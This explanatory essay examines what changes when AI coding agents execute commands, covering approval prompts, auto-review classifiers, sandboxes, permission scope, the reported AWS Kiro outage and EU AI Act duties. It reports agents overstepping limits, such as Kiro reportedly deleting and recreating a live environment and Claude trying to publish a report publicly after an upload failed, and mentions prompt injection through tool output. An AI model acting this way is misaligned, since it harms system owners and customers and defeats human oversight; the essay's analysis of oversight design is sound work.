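# Letting AI agents act on software systems: what changes when they execute instead of suggest

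## From suggesting an action to performing it

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. In software work, the tools usually include a shell, which is a text interface for giving commands to a computer. The agent often also has a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves to a system that its holder may act. With both, an agent can write code, deploy it, alter a live system or delete parts of it. Earlier AI assistants could only suggest these actions, and a person had to carry them out. Execution authority is the technical power to make an action take effect without a person carrying it out, and software teams now routinely give it to agents.

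Engineers disagree about how to handle destructive actions by agents. Some see them as ordinary access control failures, with little that is specific to AI. Some want a person to approve every consequential action. Others prefer to limit what the agent can access, or to have a second AI model check its actions. The disagreement is about what happens between the model's output and the change in a live system, most of which can be shown with a single repair job.

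### One repair, three tools

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its site, and the program crashes each time it starts because the setting that holds the database address is missing. The shop runs two copies of its site, one called production, which customers use, and one called staging, where the team tests changes first. The failure is in production, and an engineer has to fix it.

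With a chat assistant, the engineer copies the error message into a browser window, and the model returns a diagnosis and perhaps a command that would restore the previous version. Nothing in the shop changes until the engineer pastes the command into a terminal, with or without reading it, and presses Enter. The cloud service accepts the command because it comes with the engineer's credential.

Code completion suggests text inside the file being edited. The engineer opens the configuration file and types a few letters, the tool proposes the rest of the line, and the engineer presses Tab to accept it. The shop is still broken at this point because the change exists only on the engineer's laptop. In a typical team, the engineer then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review and merge into the shared code. Before the team merges the change, someone other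 than its author reads it, a step called code review. A deployment program then copies the merged code to production. This last step may be fully automatic, but a person starts it by merging.

An agent with a shell and cloud credentials can fix a failing deployment after a single instruction from an engineer. It reads the logs, finds the missing setting, edits the file, tries the new version on staging and applies it to production. Each step is a command that a program on the engineer's machine runs without anyone typing, pasting or merging it. The cloud service checks that the credential is valid, but the credential doesn't show who wrote the command.

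The engineer here has lost a checkpoint, a point at which a person or program can stop an action before it takes effect. Chat and code completion came with checkpoints because somebody had to press Enter or merge, but an agent has one only if somebody builds it. The usual form is an approval prompt, which appears while the agent works and asks for one action to be allowed or refused. Code review covers finished changes to the code, so a team may review every pull request and still have no check on a command that the agent runs directly against the cloud.

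### How a tool call becomes a command

A language model produces text and nothing else, so the step from text to effect always happens in some other program. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gave this step a standard form. A developer describes a set of functions to the model, with their names and the arguments they take. When a request calls for one of them, the model returns a JSON object, a piece of structured plain text, with the arguments filled in. For the broken shop the object might be:

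`{"tool": "shell", "command": "kubectl rollout undo deployment/shop"}`

The command in the object would restore the previous version of the site, but the object does nothing by itself, just like the chat assistant's advice. Simon Willison's blog post on the release, *OpenAI*, describes the next step, in which the developer's own code executes the function and passes the result back to the model, which then continues.

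In a coding agent, that surrounding code runs a loop. It sends the model the task, the history so far and the list of tools. It receives a tool call and checks it against any rules in force. Any checkpoint comes here, before the command runs. The code then starts the command as a process on the machine, usually with the rights of the user who launched the agent. It adds the output, including error messages, to the history and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call.

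Under this arrangement, the same model can suggest actions in one product and perform them in another, depending on the program around it and the credentials that program can use. Mistakes can also compound, because each command depends on the output of the previous one, which perhaps no person has read. OpenAI pointed to a related danger in the same June 2023 announcement. Someone had already built an exploit in which untrusted data from a tool's output contained instructions for the model to perform unintended actions. The company advised developers to take data only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any step with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

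### From completion to unattended runs

The shift took about five years. On 29 June 2021, the code-hosting company GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot, a tool that suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). Copilot went on general sale a year later, still as a completion tool inside the code editor (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month*, 2022). OpenAI introduced tool calls in June 2023, and Microsoft brought them to its Azure cloud the following month (Legenzoff, *Function calling is now available in Azure OpenAI Service*, 2023).

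Coding agents that ran shell commands, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, arrived in 2025 and often interrupted users for approval. Claude Code's original default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls "purposefully conservative", required approval for every file write and shell command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) says Codex users had to choose between frequent approvals and a Full Access mode that removed the friction and much of the oversight.

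During 2026 both companies began offering a second model that approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, and OpenAI's Auto-review followed in April. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and it later extended this to every plan. Many users had already stopped reviewing their agents' actions by then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The same post describes agents at Nuro, a self-driving company, that work on research problems overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. The figure and the example come from a vendor arguing for its own new default, but they are still good evidence that unattended work is now ordinary.

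### What current tools allow by default

Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode, in which, according to Anthropic, tool calls go through checks in a set order before they run. The user's rules for allowing, refusing or asking about particular actions apply first, with some exceptions. File reads and edits inside the project folder then mostly go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

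In the shop's case, these defaults let the agent correct the configuration file and push it to the shared repository, including the main branch, without asking anyone. They block a direct deployment to production. "Fix it" would probably not lift that block, because Anthropic requires the user's message to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, telling the agent that it can force-push does not lift the block on force-pushing unless the message also names the branch. However, if a team's deployment program releases whatever reaches the main branch, a permitted push can still put the change into production, unless the repository has its own branch protection or the classifier recognises the push as a deployment.

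Claude Code's default is stricter when a script starts it with no person present. The run starts in Manual mode, and any action that needs approval fails unless the developer has arranged for something to approve it. An unattended agent therefore has broad powers only if a developer grants them.

OpenAI starts with a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup in which Codex edits files and runs commands freely inside the project folder, with network access off, and asks the user before going further. In the broken shop example, Codex could correct the setting without asking but could not fetch the cloud logs until someone agreed. Users can route those requests to a reviewing agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning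 that a different party answers the request but the sandbox's limits stay the same.

### Why autonomy and authority are separate

Both companies have one setting for what an agent can reach and another for when it must ask. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser calls what an agent may do its authority, and how independently it may do it its autonomy. People often conflate the two when they talk about "autonomous agents". An agent that watches the shop's logs all night with a read-only credential has a lot of autonomy but hardly any authority, while one that holds the administrator's key but needs approval for each command has a lot of authority but hardly any autonomy.

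An agent's authority depends on its permission scope, the set of operations and resources that its credential or role allows. Security engineers try to give each program or person only the access its task needs, a rule known as least privilege. Permission scope also limits everything a single action could affect, which engineers call the action's reach or blast radius.

An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for, whether or not its permissions allow the action. Suppose the engineer asks for a repair, and the agent switches off a failing security test so that the shop's release will go through. The agent's credential may well allow this, but the engineer asked only for the repair.

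Long before language models, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each can range separately from fully manual to fully automatic. With a chat assistant, the engineer fetches the log, the assistant analyses the error and proposes a decision, and the engineer acts. An agent performs all four functions. A team could also have the agent collect the logs, find the cause and pick the remedy, but leave a person to apply it. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An engineer who no longer types commands has to judge the agent's commands instead, which takes a different skill.

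A more recent scale comes from ExxonMobil, where Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, grade each system twice. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run entire operations by itself. Allowed autonomy has five levels of its own:

| Level | What the system may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out one bounded task when called | Stay hands-on throughout |
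| A2 | Advise | Decide and carry out every action |
| A3 | Act, under supervision | Watch, approve or reverse |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, handle exceptions |
| A5 | Make and execute decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

A system's capability sets the maximum autonomy it may be given, but doesn't determine how much it should have within that limit. Zheng and colleagues rate one of the company's systems, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, C4 but run it at A3, because a repair job that nobody oversees can corrupt the data systems that depend on it. Another system, which answers engineers' questions about oil-field equipment, is rated C3 but runs at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Both cases illustrate how to reach and record a decision about autonomy, but neither tested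 whether the decision made anything safer.

At A3 in this scheme, a failure is a wrong action rather than wrong advice, so this level marks the line between suggestion and execution. The level is broad. It covers both an agent that asks before each command and one that acts without asking, as long as people can reverse the result or limit the damage. Zeltser, who uses five levels numbered from zero, puts a boundary between these two agents and calls it the biggest jump in authority on the scale, though by the guide's own definitions the jump is in autonomy. The boundary matters for the shop because, even though restoring the old version takes a minute, customers may meet a broken checkout before then, and restoring it does not bring back their orders.

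Zeltser also sets a level for each kind of action, so the same agent may read on its own but need a person's approval for every deletion. Practice seems to vary in a similar way. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Several safety-critical organisations limited AI to local code completion. At a national digital agency, agents helped write requirements, code and tests, while people mostly oversaw them. Other firms gave agents wide authority over coding but left architecture to people. Two of the researchers had earlier published a single five-step ladder of AI adoption, but after the interviews the team replaced it with separate dimensions for the scope of an agent's authority and the manner of human oversight. The interviews show that organisations combine the two in different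 ways, but the sample was small and chosen for variety, so it cannot show how common each arrangement is.

### A rough formula for the risk

The pieces fit into one line of arithmetic:

**expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × S**

N is the number of actions that agents propose over some period, p is the share that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that a checkpoint stops in time, and S is the average loss from one that gets through. Approval prompts, code review and automated reviewers are all meant to raise c. Tighter permissions are meant mainly to reduce S by limiting what a harmful action can reach, and a better model should lower p.

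An invented example shows how a change in one term can offset a change in another. Suppose agents at the shop propose 1,000 actions a month, of which 1%, or ten, are harmful. If a check catches 80% of those, two take effect, compared with all ten if there is no check. If the team then runs ten times as many agents without a check, 100 harmful actions take effect each month, although the agents are no worse than before. Restoring the 80% check would reduce that to 20. To get back to two, the team would need a check that catches 98%, or the 80% check and a model that errs a tenth as often.

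The example treats the four terms as independent, but they affect one another. A person who faces ten times as many prompts may stop reading them, so a rise in N can lower c. Prompts also hold N down by making the agent wait, so removing them removes both the check and a limit on N. Limits on access can affect p as well as S, because an agent that meets an obstacle looks for a way around it. In one case Anthropic describes from its own staff's use, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, which the classifier blocked. When p falls, people tend to give agents more work and wider access, so a better model can raise N and S.

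S poses a different problem because it averages losses of very different sizes. Anthropic grades the harm in agent sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 999 of every 1,000 harmful effects cost the shop $100 each and the remaining one costs $10 million. The average is about $10,100. At two harmful effects a month, the shop has about a 98% chance of getting through a year without the catastrophic one. So if it estimates S from that year's records, it will almost certainly get $100, roughly a hundredth of the true value.

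## The view that the fault lies in access control, not in AI

A team that cannot estimate S from its own records can still set an upper limit on it. If an agent's credential cannot delete the customer database, the team does not need to know how often the agent would otherwise delete it. Some engineers conclude more broadly that an agent that destroys part of a live system is one more user whose role allowed too much, and that the discipline software teams already apply to people and scripts is enough to deal with it.

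### Why the source of a command may not matter

The cloud service checks only whether the role behind a credential permits a command, not who or what wrote it. If the role permits deleting production, a typo, a bug or a thief with the credential could have deleted it long before anyone used the agent. On this view, the agent exposed a fault that someone else had introduced.

Operations engineers have long assumed that people make mistakes, so they apply least privilege, have a second person check changes to production, build limits into tools so that one command cannot remove too much, and keep backups. The second check raises c, and the other measures mainly reduce S. None of them requires anyone to know why a harmful action came up. That is an advantage with AI models, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, but an engineer can read the list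 of operations a role permits.

To challenge this view, critics need a case where the ordinary controls were in place and an agent caused serious harm anyway. If a team skipped those controls, the damage its agent did cannot show that they would have failed.

### The Cost Explorer outage

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The outage became widely known in February 2026, when the Financial Times published an account from four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that account, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes, and Kiro chose to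 "delete and recreate the environment".

The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. It added that the engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although AWS normally required it.

In a public reply on 20 February, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. The event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had inquired about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon calling the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

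Both sides agree that Cost Explorer failed in one region, that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer had too much access. In its statement, Amazon did not dispute that the engineer had worked without a second person's approval. After the outage, it made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training.

They disagree about the cause and seriousness of the outage. Amazon called it brief but gave no duration. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon also neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second, earlier disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened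 elsewhere within Amazon.

Amazon wrote an internal report on the December outage but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Without that report, it is unclear whether anyone approved the agent's deletion. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. Either somebody had changed that setting, which let the agent make the deletion without approval, or the engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked, and the checkpoint failed to prevent it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests a changed setting but does not prove it.

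The Decoder found it hard to reconcile the new safeguards with Amazon's claim of user error. That criticism weakens the phrase "user error", which blames one engineer, but not the claim that access control was at fault. When a role is broader than anyone expected, the fault is in how the company grants access, and the engineer who holds the role may have had no part in setting it up. Mandatory peer review is a sensible response, and it applies to everyone with production access, whether or not they use an agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that, "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review. Amazon came closer to this position in March 2026, when it said of an incident in its retail business that its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact (Fortune, 2026).

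### Three failures without an AI agent

Many earlier failures support Amazon's claim that the same thing could happen without AI. The most expensive was at Knight Capital, an American broker whose trading software ran out of control on 1 August 2012. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator.

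Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped the function once it had filled a customer's order, and had not retested the function. So when customers' orders reached the missed server, it kept sending new orders to the market without stopping. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million.

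Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation. It had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and no firm-wide limit that would stop trading automatically. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the whole event. It charged the firm with lacking adequate controls, and Knight paid $12 million to settle (SEC, 2013).

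Amazon's storage service, S3, failed on 28 February 2017 because of a mistyped command. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorised employee was following an established playbook to remove a few servers from a billing subsystem. The mistyped input removed more servers than intended, including some that supported the index of every object stored in the region. AWS had to completely restart that index and a related subsystem, which it had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal, and the companies affected included Slack and Trello, according to King (2017).

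The employee was authorized to run the command, so an identity check would not have stopped it. The tool did not limit how many servers a command could remove. AWS changed it to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. The new limit applies regardless of who enters the command or why the number is wrong. It is probably the best example of what the access-control view recommends.

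A month before the S3 outage, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab deleted most of a live database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the standby copy of the database had fallen behind the primary, and engineers were trying to rebuild it. The program that copies the data waits silently until the primary starts sending, but GitLab's instructions did not mention this, so the program appeared to have hung. One engineer guessed that earlier attempts had left files behind and decided to empty the standby's data directory again. The engineer ran the deletion on the primary by mistake and stopped it after a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

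GitLab lacked a working backup to limit the damage. The daily backup had been failing because the backup program was an older version than the database, and the mail server had rejected the messages reporting the failure. The routine snapshot for the staging copy was almost 24 hours old, so GitLab restored the site from one that an engineer had happened to take for testing about six hours before the deletion. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost changes made after the snapshot, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

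A narrower role might not have helped, because emptying a data directory was a normal part of the engineer's job, and the command was disastrous only on the wrong machine. GitLab therefore focused on faster recovery and on making it obvious which machine an engineer is using, rather than on blocking commands. It argued that blocking one dangerous command protects only against that command, while a good backup also protects against a failed disk. The access-control view would be of little use to GitLab if it covered only who may do what, so it has to be read more broadly.

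AWS also had a much larger failure two months before the Cost Explorer outage. The disruption of 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours, according to the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and affected services such as Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

These cases are famous because the losses were large. They show that a missing limit can cause a disaster without any AI, but they cannot show whether agents are more likely than people to cause one. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would allow a comparison.

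### When the same role passes to an agent

The main objection to the access-control view is that whether a role is safe depends on what is using it. The same permissions can be safe for a script, which does what its author wrote, but unsafe for an agent, which selects actions that nobody specified.

Suppose the shop has a nightly script that reads the status of the site, copies over the newest version and restarts the program. It runs under a role that permits 200 operations, including deleting the database, because the engineer who set it up picked a ready-made administrator role to save time. The script uses only three of them. Granting the other 197 is bad practice, but it does no harm while the script stays the same and nobody steals its credential. Now the shop gives the role to an agent and tells it to get the site working. The agent can use all 200 operations in any order. The role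 hasn't changed, but p and S have both gone up because the holder might now try to delete the database.

Amazon's claim that any tool or manual action could have caused the Cost Explorer outage is about what the role permitted, but the expected loss also depends on how likely the holder is to use each permission. A deployment script with no delete command would not have deleted the environment, however broad its role. An engineer could have, but most would probably hesitate to repair a system by deleting it while customers were using it. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent chose to do that.

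Knight Capital shows that scripts can also surprise their owners when something around them changes. Its eighth server ran its code as written, but nobody at the firm had wanted that code to run. Still, the fault was in fixed code that could be tested, and the SEC noted that retesting in 2005 could have found it. An agent is harder to test this way because it may choose a different action the next time it meets the same problem.

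### Human operators also improvise

Defenders of the access-control view can reply that the objection rests on the wrong comparison. Companies have always given powerful roles to engineers, who choose their own actions. GitLab's engineer acted on a guess. During the Knight failure, the staff tried to stop the flood of orders by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there as well and made the losses worse. Nobody had specified either action in advance. The SEC and GitLab drew lessons about double-checks, automatic limits and backups without needing a theory of why people improvise badly.

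This reply is good but incomplete. It shows that ordinary controls can cope with a holder of access who makes choices, but not that an agent can safely take over the role of the engineer who launched it. A company gives a senior engineer wide access partly because of what it knows about that person, such as their record and their caution around live systems. If AWS treated Kiro as an extension of its operator, it gave Kiro the operator's access without those grounds for trust. Defenders of the access-control view can answer that the agent should have its own role, narrower than the engineer's. But to decide what that role should contain, a team needs to know something about how agents behave.

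One of Amazon's own teams works in roughly this way. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent, built on Kiro, that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro. Its access to AWS accounts is read-only. Of all its tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put checks on the rest. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis within 14 minutes, but the engineer on call decided what to do. The post promotes an Amazon product and does not test whether read-only access prevented any harm. It does show that an agent can do much useful work on a live system without being able to change it.

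Amazon has also begun to sell controls made for agents. In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, a service meant to keep agents "on task and within bounds" (Hof, 2026, *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers*). This is an odd product for a company to offer if the involvement of AI makes no difference, even though a defender of that view could call it ordinary access control under a new name.

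Researchers have started to measure whether agents overstep more often than engineers. Peer review raises a more immediate problem, because AWS can require a second engineer to check each change to production only if engineers can read the changes as fast as they arrive.

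## The view that a person should approve consequential actions

After the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory, so that a person checks a proposed change before it reaches the live system. Some researchers want a person to approve any consequential action an agent is about to take, even if the agent's permissions are well chosen. They argue that people contribute something to the decision that neither the agent nor an access rule can.

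### What a person brings to the decision

An instruction such as "get the site working" doesn't specify whether the agent may delete an old database in the process. The engineer who gave the instruction knows the answer, or will at least recognise a step that goes too far. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that credentials cannot determine whether the deletion is allowed.

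A person can also answer for the decision. If an engineer approves a deletion that ruins the shop's records, the company can ask the engineer why, and it can retrain them or withdraw their access. Knowing this gives the engineer a reason to be careful. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mentions scholars' concern that accountability for an AI system's actions becomes harder to trace as the system becomes more autonomous. If a named person approved the action, investigators at least know whom to ask first.

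The last argument is that a person is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checker that uses the same model, context and evidence as the agent can overlook the same things. An engineer, by contrast, may remember that the accounts department still uses an old database, even if the logs don't show it.

These arguments don't all support the same choice of approver. The engineer who gave the instruction knows best what it meant, but may have come to share the agent's errors after following its reasoning for an hour. A colleague who hasn't followed that reasoning is less likely to share the errors, but must guess what the engineer intended.

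*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control. The researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed agent products and earlier research, and grouped the benefits and risks by the values they affect, such as privacy, safety and accuracy. They saw many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control and can say "no". This is their judgement from the review, and they did not measure how often agents cause harm.

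Supporters of human approval use as their main historical example a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case supports human judgement, but those people could correct the computers because they had other instruments. An engineer who has only the agent's account of a problem is less able to catch a mistake.

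Mitchell and colleagues call a system "fully autonomous" if it can write and run new code beyond predefined constraints. Coding agents routinely write and run scripts, so whether they qualify depends on the constraints around them, such as a sandbox. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous system more narrowly, as one that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. This would exclude the shop's repair agent, because an engineer sets its objective. The paper also rejects any date after which AI could become fully autonomous, because some of its arguments do not weaken with time. That seems right for the arguments about intent and responsibility, but a more accurate model would leave fewer errors for a person to catch.

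Both papers defend human control in general, but neither shows that a person should approve each command. The value of an approval depends on what the approver sees and what can change after it is given.

### Four forms of approval

When each command needs approval, the engineer sees its exact text, such as the line that restores the shop's previous version. The command runs as soon as the engineer approves it, so little has time to change. But the text may not show what the command will do. A command that runs `cleanup.sh` shows the script's name but not its contents, which the agent may have rewritten a minute earlier. The engineer also sees only one step at a time and has to guess what the agent is working toward.

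A plan lists the steps the agent intends to take, such as restoring the previous version, correcting the setting and releasing again. An engineer can review these steps before anything happens, but the agent has not chosen the commands yet. If the previous version is missing, the agent may decide to rebuild the whole environment, which the engineer never agreed to. Approving a plan controls the agent only if some program stops it when it departs from the plan.

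Sign-off by two people before deployment comes later, when the code change is finished, so they can read every altered line and the test results. A team can tie their approval to one exact version of the code, and any further edit then cancels it. Production may still change between approval and deployment, for example if another team's release goes out first. Shi and DiFranzo note that review at the pull request is too late if the agent's tests have already called an outside service or one of its commands has exposed a secret.

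A team can instead let the agent work freely until the first step that nobody can undo, and make it wait there for approval. The approver then sees one specific action, along with the work that led to it. The wait is dangerous because the system can change before the approver answers. If the agent asks at two in the morning and the engineer answers at nine, a database that was idle may have started taking customer orders.

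*The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, a November 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a similar problem with a hypothetical hospital purchasing agent. The agent loses its connection just after ordering supplies. The supplier has accepted the order, but the agent's record still shows it as unconfirmed, so a retry could lead to a second shipment. The article recommends checking the supplier's records and confirming that the original spending approval is still valid before the agent tries again. In the shop's case, an approval would lapse after a set time, and a program would check the database again just before deleting it.

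### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight and applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

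None of this requires a person to approve each action in advance. Article 14 comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face on a camera feed. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The duty concerning automation bias is weaker. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A team that sets its agent to ask for approval every minute would be creating a context that causes it.

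Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, or a safety component of such a product. It can also have a use on a closed list, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit and policing but not general software development.

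The nearest entry is critical infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres. It covers only safety components used by operators that a member state has designated as critical, and these components must directly protect against physical harm to people or property. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and excludes tools that manage trouble tickets or predict network load. An agent that deletes the shop's customer database causes serious but non-physical damage.

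Under the draft, however, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A company that turns a coding agent into a tool for ranking job applicants may also take on a provider's duties. Adding an approval step doesn't by itself remove a system from the high-risk category, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

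Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. These dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 14 therefore leaves the shop free to decide whether anyone approves its agent's actions.

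### Two requests for the same deletion

Suppose the shop's next release fails because the database server is full, and the engineer again tells the agent to get the site working. The agent decides to delete a database called `orders-2024`. In this invented case, the approval prompt might read:

> The repair requires the removal of unused resources. Shall I proceed?

Or it might read:

> Delete the database `orders-2024` from production? It contains 1.2 million customer orders from 2024, and the monthly accounts report last read it today at 03:10. The agent found no backup, and nobody can undo this deletion. It proposes the deletion because the disk is full and this would free 40 GB. The alternatives are to delete temporary log files, which would free 31 GB, or to enlarge the disk for $9 a month. Approval covers this database only and expires in 15 minutes.

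Both prompts lead to the same command. In the vague one, the agent gives its mistaken conclusion that the database is unused. The engineer could discover the mistake only by stopping to investigate. The informative prompt shows that a report read the database this morning and that a larger disk would solve the problem for $9 a month.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend that a prompt show the exact effect and the remaining alternatives. They argue that a vague confirmation leaves the user to check the action without useful evidence. They also warn against validation that relies only on the acting model's summary. The program should therefore get the last-read time and the backup date from the database server. An agent that wrongly treats the database as unused could repeat that error in a detailed prompt, where it would look more convincing.

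### When approval adds safety

Even with a detailed prompt, approval adds safety only if the approver can understand the effect, has time to consider it and is free to refuse. Someone who doesn't know what the accounts report is for will get little help from the prompt. While the site is down, every minute of careful reading costs the shop sales. An engineer whose manager has promised customers a release by noon may feel unable to say no.

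A person who refuses an action also needs a working way to stop the agent. Eurasia Review warns that if one login service controls both the agent and the override, a single failure can disable both. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the two people who confirm a biometric match to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". This covers their ability to understand the match and their power to reject it, but not whether they have enough time to review it.

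Even modest weaknesses in these conditions compound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the engineer has time to consider 80% of harmful requests, understands 80% of those, and is free to refuse 90% of the ones they understand. Then c, the share of harmful actions stopped in time, is at most about 58%.

The argument from responsibility depends on the same conditions. If the engineer had no real chance to prevent the deletion, recording their approval gave others someone to blame but made no one safer. The engineer's consent also doesn't help the customers whose orders are gone. Shi and DiFranzo observe that the person who grants permission is often not the one who needs a remedy.

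### Asking less often

Defenders of approval can accept all this and reply that teams should limit approval requests to consequential actions. Shi and DiFranzo themselves say that constant requests can lead to habitual approval, fatigue and superficial consent. They would let read-only steps proceed without approval, group low-risk steps together and pause before the first consequential change. The harder an effect is to repair, the more evidence and independent review they want beforehand. Eurasia Review similarly would let agents prepare work but have a person verify high-impact actions before agents carry them out.

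An engineer has time to read approval requests carefully if the agent makes fewer of them. If a detailed request takes two minutes to judge, reviewing 1,000 actions a month would take more than 33 hours, while reviewing only the 20 most serious would take 40 minutes.

The uneven size of losses also supports this reply, because a checkpoint that misses nearly every error can still be very valuable if it stops the one that causes most of the loss. In the earlier invented example, one harmful effect in 1,000 accounted for nearly all the loss. A person who stopped only that one would catch 0.1% of the harmful actions but prevent 99% of the loss. The average S would fall sharply, even though c would be close to zero.

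Consequential actions can be hard to recognise in advance. A team can easily list deleting a production database as an action that needs approval, but Shi and DiFranzo point out that a browser agent may find a button marked "submit" with no indication that it starts a formal process or changes who can see a record. If the team has classed such an action as routine, nobody will be asked to approve it.

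Published accounts of agents give little guidance on approving consequential actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents and found that 30 clearly distinguished actions or situations by risk, but only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action. One person did the main coding of the documents, and the sample was not representative. Some developers may also have checkpoints that they do not describe publicly.

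If a team can list certain actions in advance, it can withhold permission for them instead of requiring approval each time. For example, if an agent never needs to delete a production database, the team can withhold that permission, and nobody has to be available overnight to refuse the request.

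## The view that access limits should do the work of approval

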